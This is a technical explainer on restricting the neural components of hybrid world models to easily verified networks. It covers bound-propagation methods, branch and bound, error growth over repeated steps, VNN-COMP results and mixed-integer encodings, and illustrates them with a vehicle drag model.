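# Restricting the Neural Parts of World Models to Networks That Are Easy to Verify

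## Hybrid world models and the bounds asked of them

A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Running the model repeatedly gives predictions many steps ahead. Some world models are equations or program code written by hand, and others are neural networks trained on recorded data. A hybrid world model combines the two, using explicit equations or code for the parts of the environment that people understand well and neural networks for what the equations leave out. Each of these networks has its own defined inputs and outputs and is called a neural component of the model.

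Hybrid world models combine hand-written equations with neural networks because Newton's laws of motion need no training data, but nobody has a simple formula for how a worn tyre grips a wet road. Proving that a system is safe in the environment the model describes requires guaranteed limits on the whole model's output, since the proof has to cover every state the model can reach. Good limits can usually be proved for hand-written equations, but those that can be proved for neural networks are often far wider than the actual range of outputs.

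One response is to change the networks rather than the proof methods. The designer admits only networks that are easy to verify: small ones, piecewise-linear ones (whose graphs consist of flat pieces), ones with a built-in limit on how sharply the output can react to the input, or quantized ones, whose weights and internal signals take only a few fixed values, such as 8-bit integers or just plus and minus one. A restricted network may fit the world less well. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy is lost and how much tighter the provable bounds become, and both need exact definitions before anyone can compare them.

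### The guaranteed-safe framework

The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the broadest case for proofs over world models. It proposes that a safety-critical AI system should carry a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and the specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least a proven limit on the probability that it fails to. For a car's automated controller, the world model would cover the rest of the car, the road and the other people on it; the specification would contain rules about collisions and lawful driving; and the verifier would check the controller against those rules in every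 scenario the model allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow neural networks in the world model, but rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. On their scale from 0 to 5, a trained black-box simulator is at Level 1, one level above having no world model. Level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited, and Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a faithful simplification of physical law. A single system may mix levels. Their driving example does something similar by taking some components of its world model from data and others from experts, which makes it a hybrid world model, although they do not call it one.

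The paper briefly suggests several ways to verify neural networks in AI systems generally. It suggests replacing a network, for the purposes of the proof, with a simpler abstraction that is easier to analyse. It also suggests splitting the proof into separate obligations on separate components, using formal methods in the training itself, or replacing the network altogether with conventional, verifiable software. It mentions restricting the kind of network only in passing, when it refers to existing algorithms that verify networks "potentially belonging to some restricted class". In a footnote about a different setting, it notes that a world model with a more abstract description of the state may make verification more tractable but the predictions less accurate.

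The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has put £59 million into this agenda. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it narrowed the programme's thesis in May 2026 to general-purpose proof tools and cybersecurity, and dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems such as vehicles and power grids. Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, still includes hybrids of classical and neural components among the systems the programme wants to be able to model. Ammann judges that expressing a network formally is more a practical challenge than a semantic one, because a neural network is just a continuous function. That seems right about the semantics, but getting useful numbers out of such a function is a separate problem.

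### A vehicle with one learned force

Take a car on a straight road, with position p and speed v. The controller applies a drive force u. A time step lasts h seconds and the car has mass m. A hybrid world model of the car could be as short as this:

- next position = p + h · v
- next speed = v + (h/m) · (u − N(v))

Everything here is school physics except N, a neural component that takes in the speed and returns the force resisting the car's motion, which is air drag plus the rolling resistance of the tyres. A fuller model would add steering and a second network that computes the sideways force of the tyres, mainly from the angle between where a wheel points and where it is going. It would still use known equations of motion, with networks supplying these forces.

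People also demonstrate verification software on problems of this form. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a leading verifier, opens with a system whose next state is the present state plus 0.1 times the output of a small network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The tutorial uses the verifier to compute limits on the next state that hold for every starting state between −1 and 1.

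Suppose the specification is that the car stops before an obstacle. To prove this, the verifier needs the reachable set, which is all the states the model can be in after a given number of steps from a given set of starting states. The starting set contains infinitely many speeds, so the verifier can't test them one at a time. Li and colleagues note that computing the exact reachable set is in general intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear and networks are in the loop. Verifiers therefore compute an enclosure, a region that certainly contains the reachable set and probably some other states.

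The enclosure depends on certified bounds, which are ranges proved to contain every output a network or model can give for a stated set of inputs. Suppose the car weighs 1,500 kilograms, a step lasts a tenth of a second, and the inputs are speeds from 24 to 26 metres per second. Over those speeds, the network's true output ranges from 390 to 430 newtons, but the verifier can prove only that it lies between 250 and 590. This certified bound is correct, but it is 340 newtons wide, while the true range is 40 newtons wide. The excess of 300 newtons is the bound's looseness.

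Multiplied by h/m, those 300 newtons make the range for the next speed 0.02 metres per second wider than a tight bound on the force would. The excess is small, but the next step has to start from the widened range, and the excess can grow with every further step and with the size of the network. Eventually the enclosure may reach the obstacle even though no state of the model does, and the verifier then fails to prove that the model avoids it.

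### How a verifier computes a bound

Most of the networks in question use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A ReLU neuron computes z by adding a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs. If z is positive, the neuron is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. It is easy to work out which case applies for a single input, but z may change sign across a set of inputs. If z is positive throughout the set, or negative throughout, the neuron is linear on that set because it always outputs z or always outputs 0. A neuron that can be either on or off within the set is called unstable, and unstable neurons make proofs about these networks difficult.

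A network of two neurons is enough to show what goes wrong. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1.

When x is below 0, the right-hand neuron is off and f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. When x is above 0, both neurons are on and f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. So the true range of f is [0, 1].

**Interval bound propagation** computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer, and ignores how neurons depend on each other. Here x + 1 lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + 1) lies in [0, 2], and x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. To bound the difference, the method takes the worst combination at each end, which gives 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The certified bound is therefore [−1, 2], three times as wide as the true range. Neither end is attainable. Reaching 2 would require x = 1 in the left-hand neuron and x ≤ 0 in the right-hand one, but both neurons receive the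 same x.

**Linear relaxation**, the method used by the CROWN family of verifiers, encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines, so every bound remains a linear expression in the input x and terms in x can cancel. Li and colleagues give the lines for a ReLU neuron whose sum z lies between ℓ and u. If the neuron is always on, both lines are z, and if it is always off, both are 0, so a stable neuron adds no error. If the neuron is unstable, meaning it can be either on or off, the upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU curve and equals u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). The lower line is αz, for any α from 0 to 1.

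Apply this to f. The sum x + 1 never goes below 0, so ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. The other neuron is unstable, with ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so its upper line is (x + 1)/2 and its lower line is αx. Since f subtracts this neuron, the lines swap roles:

- f(x) is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never less than 0.
- f(x) is at most (x + 1) − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x, which is never more than 2 − α.

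With α = 1 the lower line for ReLU(x) is x, and the certified bound comes out as [0, 1], with no looseness at all. With α = 0 the lower line is 0 and the bound is [0, 2]. Both are correct proofs about the same network. All that differs is the slope of one line, and a verifier is free to try several slopes and keep the best result. (A perfect score is a courtesy of the example, which has a single unstable neuron. With many of them, one set of lines rarely suits every input.)

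In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU in the last layer with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, substitutes the sums from the layer before, and repeats until only the input is left. The lines depend on ℓ and u, so each hidden neuron needs its own limits first. The tightest way to get them is to run the same procedure on the part of the network that feeds that neuron. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient in ordinary training, according to Li and colleagues, so a verifier can run a great many of them.

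A cruder method ignores individual neurons and uses the function's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For f it is 1, because the graph is never steeper than one unit per unit. Since f(0) = 1 and no input is further than 1 from 0, every output must lie in [0, 2]. In the car, suppose that N(25) = 410 newtons and that N has a Lipschitz constant of 25 newtons per metre per second. Then between 24 and 26 metres per second the force lies between 385 and 435 newtons, a range only 10 newtons wider than the true one. This calculation takes one evaluation of N and one multiplication. But someone has to prove the figure of 25, and for a network that was not designed to make this easy, the provable figure may be many times the real one.

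### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and all the methods above are sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it also finds a proof or a counterexample for every question it accepts. Interval bound propagation is not complete. For example, f always stays below 1.5, but interval bound propagation gives an upper limit of 2, so it cannot prove this.

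Branch and bound is the usual way to turn an incomplete method into a complete one. It cuts the input set into pieces, bounds each piece separately, and cuts again wherever the bound is inconclusive. If we cut the example at x = 0, each piece has only stable neurons, and linear relaxation becomes exact on both, whatever α was before. Interval propagation gains much less. On the piece from 0 to 1 it still gives an upper limit of 2, because its error there comes entirely from treating the two occurrences of x as unrelated. On a piece of width w in that region its upper limit is 1 + w, so it needs pieces narrower than one half to prove that f stays below 1.5. A looser method can often reach the same proof, but it needs more pieces.

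Li and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as running these steps in sequence. The software first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent. If it finds none, it makes one bounding pass without splitting the problem. If that pass is inconclusive, it starts branching and processes tens of thousands of pieces in parallel on a graphics processor. If branching reaches its time limit, the answer is "unknown", which is no more useful for a safety case than the answer an incomplete verifier would have given. A complete verifier is guaranteed to settle the question only if it has unlimited time, and the number of pieces can grow steeply with the number of inputs and unstable neurons.

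A developer can also tighten the bounds before verification begins through certified training, which includes a network's certified bounds in its training loss. Most measurements of how well this works come from image classifiers. These are usually scored by certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and provably keeps right under every perturbation up to a stated size. A world model's neural components output forces, temperatures or positions rather than classes, and the width of the bound itself matters, so results on classifiers apply only partly.

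### Loose bounds and wrong models

Suppose the verifier correctly proves that N stays between 390 and 430 newtons, but the developers collected their training data on calm days. When the car drives at 25 metres per second with a strong tailwind, the network predicts that a force of 410 newtons is holding it back, but the real force is 260 newtons. The car loses less speed than the model predicts, and it may hit an obstacle that the proof placed beyond its stopping distance. The proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model matches the real car.

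The relevant quantity is model error, the largest difference, over a stated region, between the model's one-step prediction and what the real system does. In the tailwind, the predicted next speed is off by 150 newtons times h/m, or 0.01 metres per second, so the model error over any region that includes this situation is at least that large. The real force of 260 newtons falls inside the earlier loose bound of 250 to 590 newtons only by luck, so the looseness of the bound is not a reliable safety margin. The bound's width came from the network's arithmetic, which has no connection to the weather, and a slightly stronger wind would have carried the force outside the bound.

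Looseness and model error weaken a guarantee in opposite directions. A loose bound makes the verifier reject safe systems, which is expensive and can make verification useless. An unacknowledged model error can lead the verifier to certify a dangerous car, which looseness alone never does. Developers can reduce looseness at a desk by using better relaxations, more branching or a network that is easier to verify. They cannot find model error by studying the network alone, because that requires comparing the model with what happens on the road.

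*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives systems engineers' usual distinction between verification, which checks whether the builder built the system right, and validation, which checks whether the builder built the right system. A proof over a world model also depends on whether the model is right about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues address this in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 percent after a hundred steps of the car model, or ten seconds of driving. The formula accounts for how often the model is wrong but not by how much, so it does not replace a limit on the size of the error. Dalrymple and colleagues advise writing the uncertainty into the model, monitoring at run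 time whether its assumptions still hold, and keeping a trustworthy backup that can take over when they do not.

The error is also hard to estimate. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, observes that current estimates of the gap between a learned model and its environment are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. His example is a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely visited, and its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model's training data didn't include the forklifts that drive there. Even if a verifier computed perfect bounds on that model, the robot would still be in danger. Restricting the network to one that is easy to verify wouldn't help, because the forklifts would still be missing from its training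 data. In the car example, a restriction could even add to the error, because a very small N may be unable to fit the drag curve closely on the calm days it was trained for.

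## Why bounds loosen with network size, depth and repeated steps

If a network has hundreds of neurons instead of the two in f, a verifier either splits the problem into a great many cases or accepts somewhat loose bounds. Running the model for many steps can then multiply that looseness.

### The cost of an exact answer

Computing exact bounds on a network's output is NP-complete, a result that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, credit to Katz and colleagues (2017). No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

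Verifying a ReLU network can be hard because the network can encode a logic puzzle. The satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not d". Each variable becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(d − a − b) outputs 1 if the example clause fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but a few more neurons can detect these by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input passes all these tests, and whether one does is a question about the network's outputs. A verifier that answered every such question quickly would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

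*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hundred test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built on this principle for an annual contest between verifiers. His networks have a single hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. So even a shallow network can be hard to verify, and rounding its weights to a few fixed values doesn't make the worst case easy.

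In branch and bound, cutting a ReLU neuron at zero gives two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off, so cutting k neurons can give 2ᵏ subproblems, or about a billion for 30 unstable neurons. Verifiers rarely need all of them, since they split only the inconclusive ones. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the trees of subproblems that α,β-CROWN built for five image classifiers. Tree sizes ranged from 163 for one handwritten-digit network to 2,535 for another. They also found that a subproblem's bound was almost never worse than that of the problem it came from, and used this to skip levels of the tree, which cut average verification time by 17 to 30 percent. Looser bounds that force one extra level of splitting throughout the tree would more than cancel that saving.

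The number of unstable neurons depends on both the function and the network used to compute it. ReluSplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues include among the competition's benchmarks, turns a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify. A verifier can therefore bound some networks more tightly than others that compute the same function, which is a reason to think that restricting the network might help.

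### Losses at each layer

Linear relaxation adds looseness only at unstable neurons. If an unstable neuron's sum z has limits ℓ < 0 < u, the upper line is furthest above the ReLU curve at z = 0, where the gap is −ℓu/(u − ℓ). With limits of −1 and 1 the gap is 0.5, and with −2 and 2 it is 1. These limits come from bounds on the earlier layers, so any looseness in those bounds widens the gap.

Loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. Suppose z actually lies between 0.1 and 2.1, so the neuron is always on, but the verifier can prove only that z lies between −0.4 and 2.6. It must then treat the neuron as unstable, and its upper line is up to a third of a unit above the true output. The verifier then computes the next layer's bounds from this wider range.

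Interval bound propagation also ignores cancellation at every layer, even where all neurons are stable. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) measure the resulting looseness in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They define tightness as the width of the smallest box around the true outputs, divided by the width of the box that interval bound propagation gives. A tightness of 1 means that the two boxes are equally wide, and 0.01 means that the computed box is a hundred times too wide.

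For their proofs they leave out the ReLUs and study deep linear networks, which simply multiply the input by one weight matrix after another. With two matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box of radius ε, the two output radii are:

- smallest box: |W₂W₁|ε
- interval bound propagation: |W₂||W₁|ε

The formulas differ only in when they take absolute values. If an input reaches an output along one path with weight 3 and another with weight −2, its true effect is 1, but the interval method adds the absolute values and gets 5.

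In a freshly initialised network, the weights have random signs. With d hidden neurons, there are d paths from each input to each output. The sum of the paths' contributions typically grows like √d, because many terms cancel, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. Mao and colleagues prove that the tightness of a two-layer linear network with random Gaussian weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Their formula gives a tightness of about 0.31 for 16 hidden neurons and 0.056 for 500.

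Depth loosens bounds more than width does, because the losses multiply across layers. The tightness of a network with L layers and at least d neurons in each hidden layer is at most the two-layer figure for d neurons raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. For ten layers, tightness is below 0.003 with 16 neurons per layer and below one in a million with 500. Adding the ReLUs back improves the figure for wide two-layer networks by a factor of only about √2. In experiments on untrained convolutional ReLU networks, tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

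These figures need some care. Linear relaxation would bound a deep linear network exactly, as there is nothing to relax, so the theorems describe only the cheapest method. They also describe networks that nobody has trained yet, and training changes tightness enormously. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on a four-layer network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, allowing every pixel value to change by up to 2/255:

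| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (trains on adversarial examples, no bounds) | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT (certified training without interval bounds) | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R (interval bounds as a weak penalty) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR (interval bounds on a small part of the input set) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
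| IBP (interval bounds on the whole input set) | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Full interval training made the bounds about 800 times tighter than PGD training did, but the network lost 18 points of accuracy. The network with the best certified accuracy in the table has interval bounds that are thirty times too wide. This is possible because the final verification can use a more precise method than interval bounds. Mao and colleagues, for instance, certified their networks with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound tool. A classifier also needs bounds only tight enough to keep the right class ahead of the others, so a very tight network may be more useful in a world model than the table suggests.

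The accuracy is lost because requiring exact interval bounds severely restricts the network. In a two-layer linear network, all the paths from a given input to a given output must have effects of the same sign. If the network has ten inputs and ten outputs and no weight is zero, a designer can freely choose the signs of only 19 of the 100 overall effects, and these determine the signs of the other 81. The forces on a vehicle need not fit this pattern.

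Depth and width also affect trained networks differently. When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with interval bounds, certified accuracy on the training data peaked at seven layers. Widening the seven-layer network from half to 16 times its usual width kept raising that accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A very narrow layer can even loosen the bounds. Linearly compressing a large input to k neurons and reconstructing it can leave every data point unchanged, but on average it widens an interval box by a factor of about 2k/π, or 20 for k = 32. With interval bounds, there is therefore a much stronger case for limiting depth than for limiting width.

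### Multiplying Lipschitz constants

Bounds based on Lipschitz constants ignore cancellation in a different way. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a valid constant for the whole network. *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) points out that computing the smallest valid constant is intractable, so verifiers use loose upper bounds.

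If five layers each have a constant of 2, the product is 2⁵ = 32. The product is accurate only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose layers one, three and five double the first coordinate and halve the second, while layers two and four do the opposite. Most of the stretching cancels and the true constant is 2, so the product is 16 times too large.

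The same overstatement would raise the car's constant from 25 to 400 newtons per metre per second. For speeds between 24 and 26 metres per second, the verifier could then prove only that the drag force lies between 10 and 810 newtons, a range more than twice as wide as the earlier loose bound of 250 to 590.

When Badings and colleagues verify a neural controller, an overestimated Lipschitz constant forces them to check many more states. They train a second network, called a certificate, whose value must fall on average with every step the system takes. Their verifier can't check this in every state, so it checks a grid of states and uses a Lipschitz constant K to cover the states in between. At each grid point the certificate has to fall by more than roughly τK, where τ is the grid spacing and K is a product of the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the controller and the dynamics. If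 K is 16 times too large, the grid has to be 16 times finer to leave the same margin. That means 256 times as many points for a system with two state variables and 65,536 times as many for one with four.

They respond by computing tighter Lipschitz constants for ordinary networks and by refining the grid only where a check fails. They also use interval bound propagation wherever the condition allows, because they find that it generally gives tighter bounds than Lipschitz constants do, although interval bounds can themselves be loose. Other designers build each layer with a norm of at most 1, so that the product of the layers' norms cannot grow.

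### Fifty steps instead of one

How much these problems grow over repeated steps depends mainly on the Lipschitz constant of the model as a whole. Let F be one step of the model, with Lipschitz constant L, and start two states a distance e(0) apart. One state follows F exactly. The other follows F too, but shifts by up to δ at each step. In a single step F stretches the existing distance by at most a factor of L, and the shift adds at most δ:

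e(t+1) ≤ L · e(t) + δ

The shift δ can stand for model error, in which case e(t) limits how far the real system may be from the prediction. It can also stand for the looseness that a verifier adds at each step. Applying the inequality twice gives e(2) ≤ L²·e(0) + Lδ + δ, and after t steps the terms with δ form a geometric series:

e(t) ≤ Lᵗ · e(0) + δ · (Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the second term is tδ. With δ = 0.01 and e(0) = 0, the bound on e(t) comes to:

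| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.080 | 0.185 | 0.199 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 | 4.1 million |

For L = 0.95, the model shrinks old deviations while each step adds new ones, and the bound never exceeds δ/(1 − L) = 0.2. For L = 1.2, the bound grows exponentially, so reducing δ helps little. Halving δ gives about four more steps before the bound reaches the same width, and reducing it a thousandfold gives 38.

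The verifier has to use the L it can prove, which may be larger than the true one. If the true value is 0.95 and the provable value is 1.2, the 50-step bound rises from 0.185 to 455. In the car example, drag increases with speed, so two cars with the same drive force and slightly different speeds drift towards the same speed, and the true L for the speed is just below 1. If the verifier uses only the fact that N has a Lipschitz constant of 25, it must also allow for drag that falls as speed rises, which gives L = 1 + (0.1/1,500) · 25, or about 1.0017. Over 600 steps, which is a minute of driving, this L allows an initial difference in speed to grow by a factor of up to 2.7. With the inflated constant of 400, the factor is about 7 million.

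Even when L is 1, the shape the verifier uses to store the set of possible states can loosen the bounds. The simplest shape is a box, with one range for each state variable. Suppose each step rotates the state slightly about a centre, as happens to the height and vertical speed of a car body bouncing on undamped springs, in suitable units. A rotated box doesn't fit inside an upright box of the same size, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger one, which the next step then rotates. If each step rotates a square box by a small angle θ, its sides grow by a factor of cos θ + sin θ. For θ = 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, that is 9.5 percent per step, so after 50 steps the box is 93 times as wide as at the start, even though the true set hasn't grown.

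Some tools avoid much of this loosening by using shapes with slanted sides. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which are shapes formed by adding line segments. A verifier can also treat several steps as one computation and put a box around the state only at the end. But fifty steps of a network with two hidden layers make a computation with a hundred hidden layers, so the bounds loosen with depth instead.

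### What current verifiers can settle

VNN-COMP is the best evidence of what verifiers can do in practice. Researchers propose benchmarks, each a set of networks with properties to prove or refute, and the organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each problem has a time limit, and the limits within a benchmark normally add up to no more than six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that seven tools finished the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools, with 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks.

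α,β-CROWN won both times. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

The 94 percent covers very different kinds of problem. In the table, the solved share is that of the best tool on each benchmark, and the time limits are averages where they vary:

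| Benchmark (2026) | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve: safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 90 s | 100% |
| ACAS Xu: aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 100% |
| cGAN: generated camera images of a vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million | 5 | about 17 min | 95% |
| CORA: image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 30 s | 84% |
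| CIFAR-100: image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 80% |

Cersyve comes closest to a hybrid world model. Each of its networks includes the system's dynamics and its controller, and the verifier must cover an entire bounded state space. Three tools solved all 12 Cersyve problems. Three tools also solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, although the original verification runs took up to several days and some never finished. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons, so in principle there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases to check. In practice, far fewer can occur because the networks have only five inputs, and a verifier can also split the input set into smaller parts.

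The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters, judging by the cGAN benchmark, where networks of up to 68 million parameters take only five inputs. But the cGAN problems restrict those inputs to small ranges, and the image classifier problems cover only small changes to a given picture. A reachable set usually covers a much larger region, so a high score on large networks doesn't show that a verifier could bound a world model of the same size. The scores also count counterexamples as well as proofs. On the CORA benchmark, the best tools solved 152 of 180 problems, but only 25 of those answers were proofs.

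Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed a benchmark that shows the cost of a larger network more directly. He trained image classifiers with certified training and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 2/255, Ladner and colleagues give these results for a seven-layer network and a wider version:

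| | Standard width | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.5% | 85.4% |
| Certified robust accuracy | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Timed out | 6.6% | 14.3% |

If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network would score 74.6 percent and the standard one 72.6 percent. The wider network may be more robust, but verification could not establish this within the time limit. Widening does not always increase timeouts. For changes of up to 8/255, their share stayed at 1.3 percent.

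All these scores depend on the verifiers' answers being right. In 2026 the organisers recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, a new tool, had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and even α,β-CROWN had one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to catch, because the organisers can expose it only if another tool finds a valid counterexample or they know the answer in advance. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples deliberately placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them.

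Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers run networks in finite precision, so rounding can put an output close to a limit on either side of it. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require a proof from every tool that reports that a property holds.

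## Small piecewise-linear networks

For the car on the straight road, a network that computes the resisting force can be small enough to write out by hand. Suppose the true resistance is 160 + 0.4v² newtons, which comes to about 390 newtons at 24 metres per second and 430 at 26. At speeds up to 30 metres per second, this network follows the curve to within 0.63 newtons:

N(v) = 160 + ReLU(v) + 2 · [ReLU(v − 2.5) + ReLU(v − 5) + … + ReLU(v − 27.5)]

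N has twelve neurons, and its graph has twelve straight pieces. Each of the eleven neurons in the brackets turns on at a different speed and makes the graph steeper above that speed. Between 24 and 26 metres per second, only the neuron that turns on at 25 is unstable, so the graph is straight from 24 to 25 and from 25 to 26. A verifier can therefore evaluate N at 24, 25 and 26 and conclude that the force lies between 391 and 431 newtons. This bound is exact. Replacing the curve with straight pieces changes the predicted next speed by at most 0.00004 metres per second.

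### Exact bounds from straight pieces

Every ReLU network has this structure, although with several inputs the pieces are flat regions instead of line segments. Once we fix whether each neuron is on (passing on its sum) or off (outputting zero), the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs that produce a given combination of states form a region with flat sides, because each neuron adds the condition that a linear expression is positive if the neuron is on, or not positive if it is off. A network with k neurons has at most 2ᵏ combinations of states, so the number of regions is finite.

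A mixed-integer program can describe all the regions at once. This is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's sum z lies between ℓ and u, its output y has to satisfy four constraints, given here as in Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics*:

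- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − ℓ · (1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z leaves only y = z. If a = 0, the third becomes y ≤ 0, which leaves only y = 0. Stable neurons don't need a variable like a. A solver minimises and then maximises the network's output under these constraints to find the exact ends of its range. The car's other equations are also linear, so adding them to the same program gives exact limits for a full step of the hybrid model. Covering fifty steps requires fifty copies of the network's constraints.

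The solver normally uses branch and bound. It first lets the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. The highest possible y is then u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), the same upper line that linear relaxation uses, so loose limits on z slow down an exact solver as well. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) describes a common version of the encoding that replaces ℓ and u with a single number, the larger of their absolute values. For limits of −1 and 3, this doubles the highest y at z = 0 from 0.75 to 1.5. The final answer is the same, but the solver may have to search longer.

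Xu and colleagues also found that the usual encoding has more whole-number variables than necessary. When the solver minimises the output, it already pushes y down to the larger of 0 and z for any neuron in the last hidden layer with a positive weight to the output, so that neuron's variable a can be dropped. When the solver maximises, the same is true of neurons with negative weights. Across the two problems, this removes half the variables in the last hidden layer. They also proved that variables in earlier layers can't be removed this way unless P = NP. Their verifier, LayerABS, therefore treats each layer in turn as the last one and uses the resulting tighter limits to settle the state of later neurons. In the paper's tests, this cut verification time by up to 67 percent compared with β-CROWN, the branching method in α,β-CROWN.

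Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no straight pieces. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) defines a neuron as stable only if its upper and lower bounding functions coincide over the whole range of its input z. Two straight lines can't coincide around a curve, so a tanh neuron is unstable on every range wider than a point. Halving the range shrinks the gap between the lines to about a quarter. Branch and bound, which Shi and colleagues extended to such functions, can therefore make the bound as tight as needed, but no finite number of splits makes it exact. A ReLU neuron's bounds become exact after one split, at zero. This difference hardly matters if a property holds by a wide margin.

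In the worst case, the number of cases an exact verifier must check doubles with each unstable ReLU neuron, so stabilising ten neurons divides that number by about a thousand. Several design methods aim to reduce the number of unstable neurons, and others reduce how much each one loosens the verifier's bounds.

### Removing neurons and weights

A designer can use fewer neurons. Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research reporting that training a large network and then cutting it down works better than training a small one from the start. In 2023 they did this with networks that predict physical motion. Their procedure replaces most of the ReLUs with either zero or a function that returns its input unchanged, and retrains the network as the number of remaining ReLUs falls. Both replacements are linear, so neither needs an integer variable.

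On a test function with two inputs and four linear pieces, the procedure cut the network from 576 ReLUs to 2 and still recovered the pieces almost exactly. In simulations of pushing an object, sorting several objects and shaping a rope, the reduced networks' prediction errors largely overlapped with those of the full networks. Because a solver could find the best plan for a reduced network, some less accurate models controlled the objects better than more accurate ones.

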